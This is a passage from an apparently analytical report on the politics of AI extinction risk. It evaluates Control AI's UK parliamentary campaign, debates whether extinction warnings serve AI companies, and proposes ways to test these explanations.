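lgonza and a co-author have since evaluated the campaign, but they are not independent. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some Control AI staff founded and that works with the organisation, and Control AI commented on their draft. They report 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat in the Westminster parliament, roughly half of them MPs. Just under half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. With about three staff working on it, they conclude, it was among the fastest and most efficient campaigns in recent British politics.

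That ranking depends on counting peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The figures for MPs alone, calculated from the evaluation's data, look less exceptional.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Duration | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 9.8 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 | 12 months | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | 5.5 years | 2.9 |
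| Control AI | About 46 | 16 months | 2.9 |

Control AI had a harder subject than the other campaigns, which dealt with issues every MP already knew about, and the Big Ask had over 100 staff. The evaluation counts from December 2024, but García Martínez says the briefings began that September, and counting from then would make the campaign look slower.

Better evidence of commitment comes from an amendment that the MP Alex Sobel proposed in March 2026 with Control AI's help. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Proposing a specific legal power is a bigger step than signing a statement, but 11 is far fewer than the 46 MPs who signed.

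### Does talk of extinction serve the companies?

Some critics think official debate already gives extinction too much attention. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the debate and fill it with extreme promises and threats. They want more scepticism towards people with a financial or political stake in their own predictions. They also draw on a finding from the sociology of technology that people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those a step away. They think this debate drowns out ordinary researchers and discourages the public from taking part.

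Their survey supports part of this, because few researchers name existential risk as their main worry. But it did not measure what the media or officials discuss. In counts of news articles up to 2024, existential threats make up a small share of AI risk coverage, and none of the four summit statements mentions extinction. Some of the people who gave the 2026 warnings, such as Jacob Coxon, had built the models themselves, so distance from the technology can't explain their alarm.

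Other critics say that extinction talk attracts investment and helps companies avoid regulation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as a formal argument. The first premise is that discussing existential risk has four effects, and the second is that these effects distract people from the harm AI does today. The paper then examines each effect.

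| Claimed effect of discussing existential risk | Objection by Swoboda and colleagues |
|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Investment did soar, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and argue for self-regulation | Executives are powerful in many industries, where they usually play risks down |
| Companies steer debate towards the future | They also respond publicly to present harms, which damage their brands |
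| Politicians legislate about the future | California's governor signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk |

They also reject the second premise, because attention is not a fixed quantity and people who worry about extinction often support regulating AI now. They accept some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Overall, they find the argument largely unsupported.

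Swoboda and colleagues rely on examples, and others could respond with different ones. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. Their California example is also out of date, since the same governor signed a law on catastrophic risk in 2025.

Trends over several years are stronger evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract from other concerns about AI. At the leading AI conferences, safety research grew rapidly while the share of ethics papers held steady. By the Paris summit, governments had dropped catastrophe, bias and privacy from their joint statements. If warnings of catastrophe had been crowding out bias and privacy, those subjects should have gained space when the warnings stopped. In their experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also found little distraction among individual readers.

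The claim about self-regulation has some recent support. The voluntary White House accord came three weeks after Coxon's resignation. But that month members of Congress also introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, so voluntary promises were not the only response to the warnings.

The sources of political money make it harder to see extinction talk as an industry strategy. Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three manifestos, one from each of three camps:

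- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone, wants an international "off switch" for its development.
- Andreessen believes that technology and free markets can solve every material problem, and treats people who urge caution as enemies of progress.
- The Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, wants affected communities to shape technology and to be able to refuse it.

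Andreessen is also among the largest donors to the campaign for lighter regulation. At least this part of the industry opposes regulation by dismissing warnings of extinction rather than repeating them.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of the three camps presents the future as fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy, and that this narrows the choices governments consider. They studied only one text from each camp, and they say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers. Politicians can also adopt part of an argument without the rest. Trump, for example, has adopted the word "superintelligence" and the idea that whoever builds it first will win, but not the conclusion that nobody should build it yet. This fits a 2023 *Nature* editorial's complaint that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race.

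### What fits whom, and how to find out

Standards of evidence explain the gap best at conferences, because reviewers want results they can check. Company influence may also contribute. Most of the AI researchers in University College London's survey thought the industry had too much say over research priorities. A study could test this by following researchers who move from a university to a company and seeing whether their research topics change. If they do, employers as well as reviewers influence what researchers study.

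Commercial interest explains what companies leave out of their official documents, and fear of seeming extreme may explain the documents' calm tone. An anonymous survey of staff would help test Coxon's claim that executives are more afraid than they admit. Researchers could also compare what companies tell the public with what they ask of lawmakers. In an existing study, Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI law and found that companies and other groups described AI's risks quite differently.

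A ministry's mandate is the explanation that best fits what it writes, while ignorance and embarrassment probably both keep legislators from mentioning extinction. Company influence and a sincere belief in growth are both plausible reasons why officials prefer voluntary measures. Comparing documents from a growth ministry and a security agency in the same country and month would isolate the effect of mandate.

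A randomised trial could test whether MPs haven't signed because they don't know about the risk or because they are embarrassed to. Control AI could brief some randomly chosen MPs on the risk, and give others the same briefing with a list of colleagues who have already signed. If the list made no difference, the first group must mainly have lacked information. If many more MPs signed after seeing the list, they had probably been waiting for someone else to go first.
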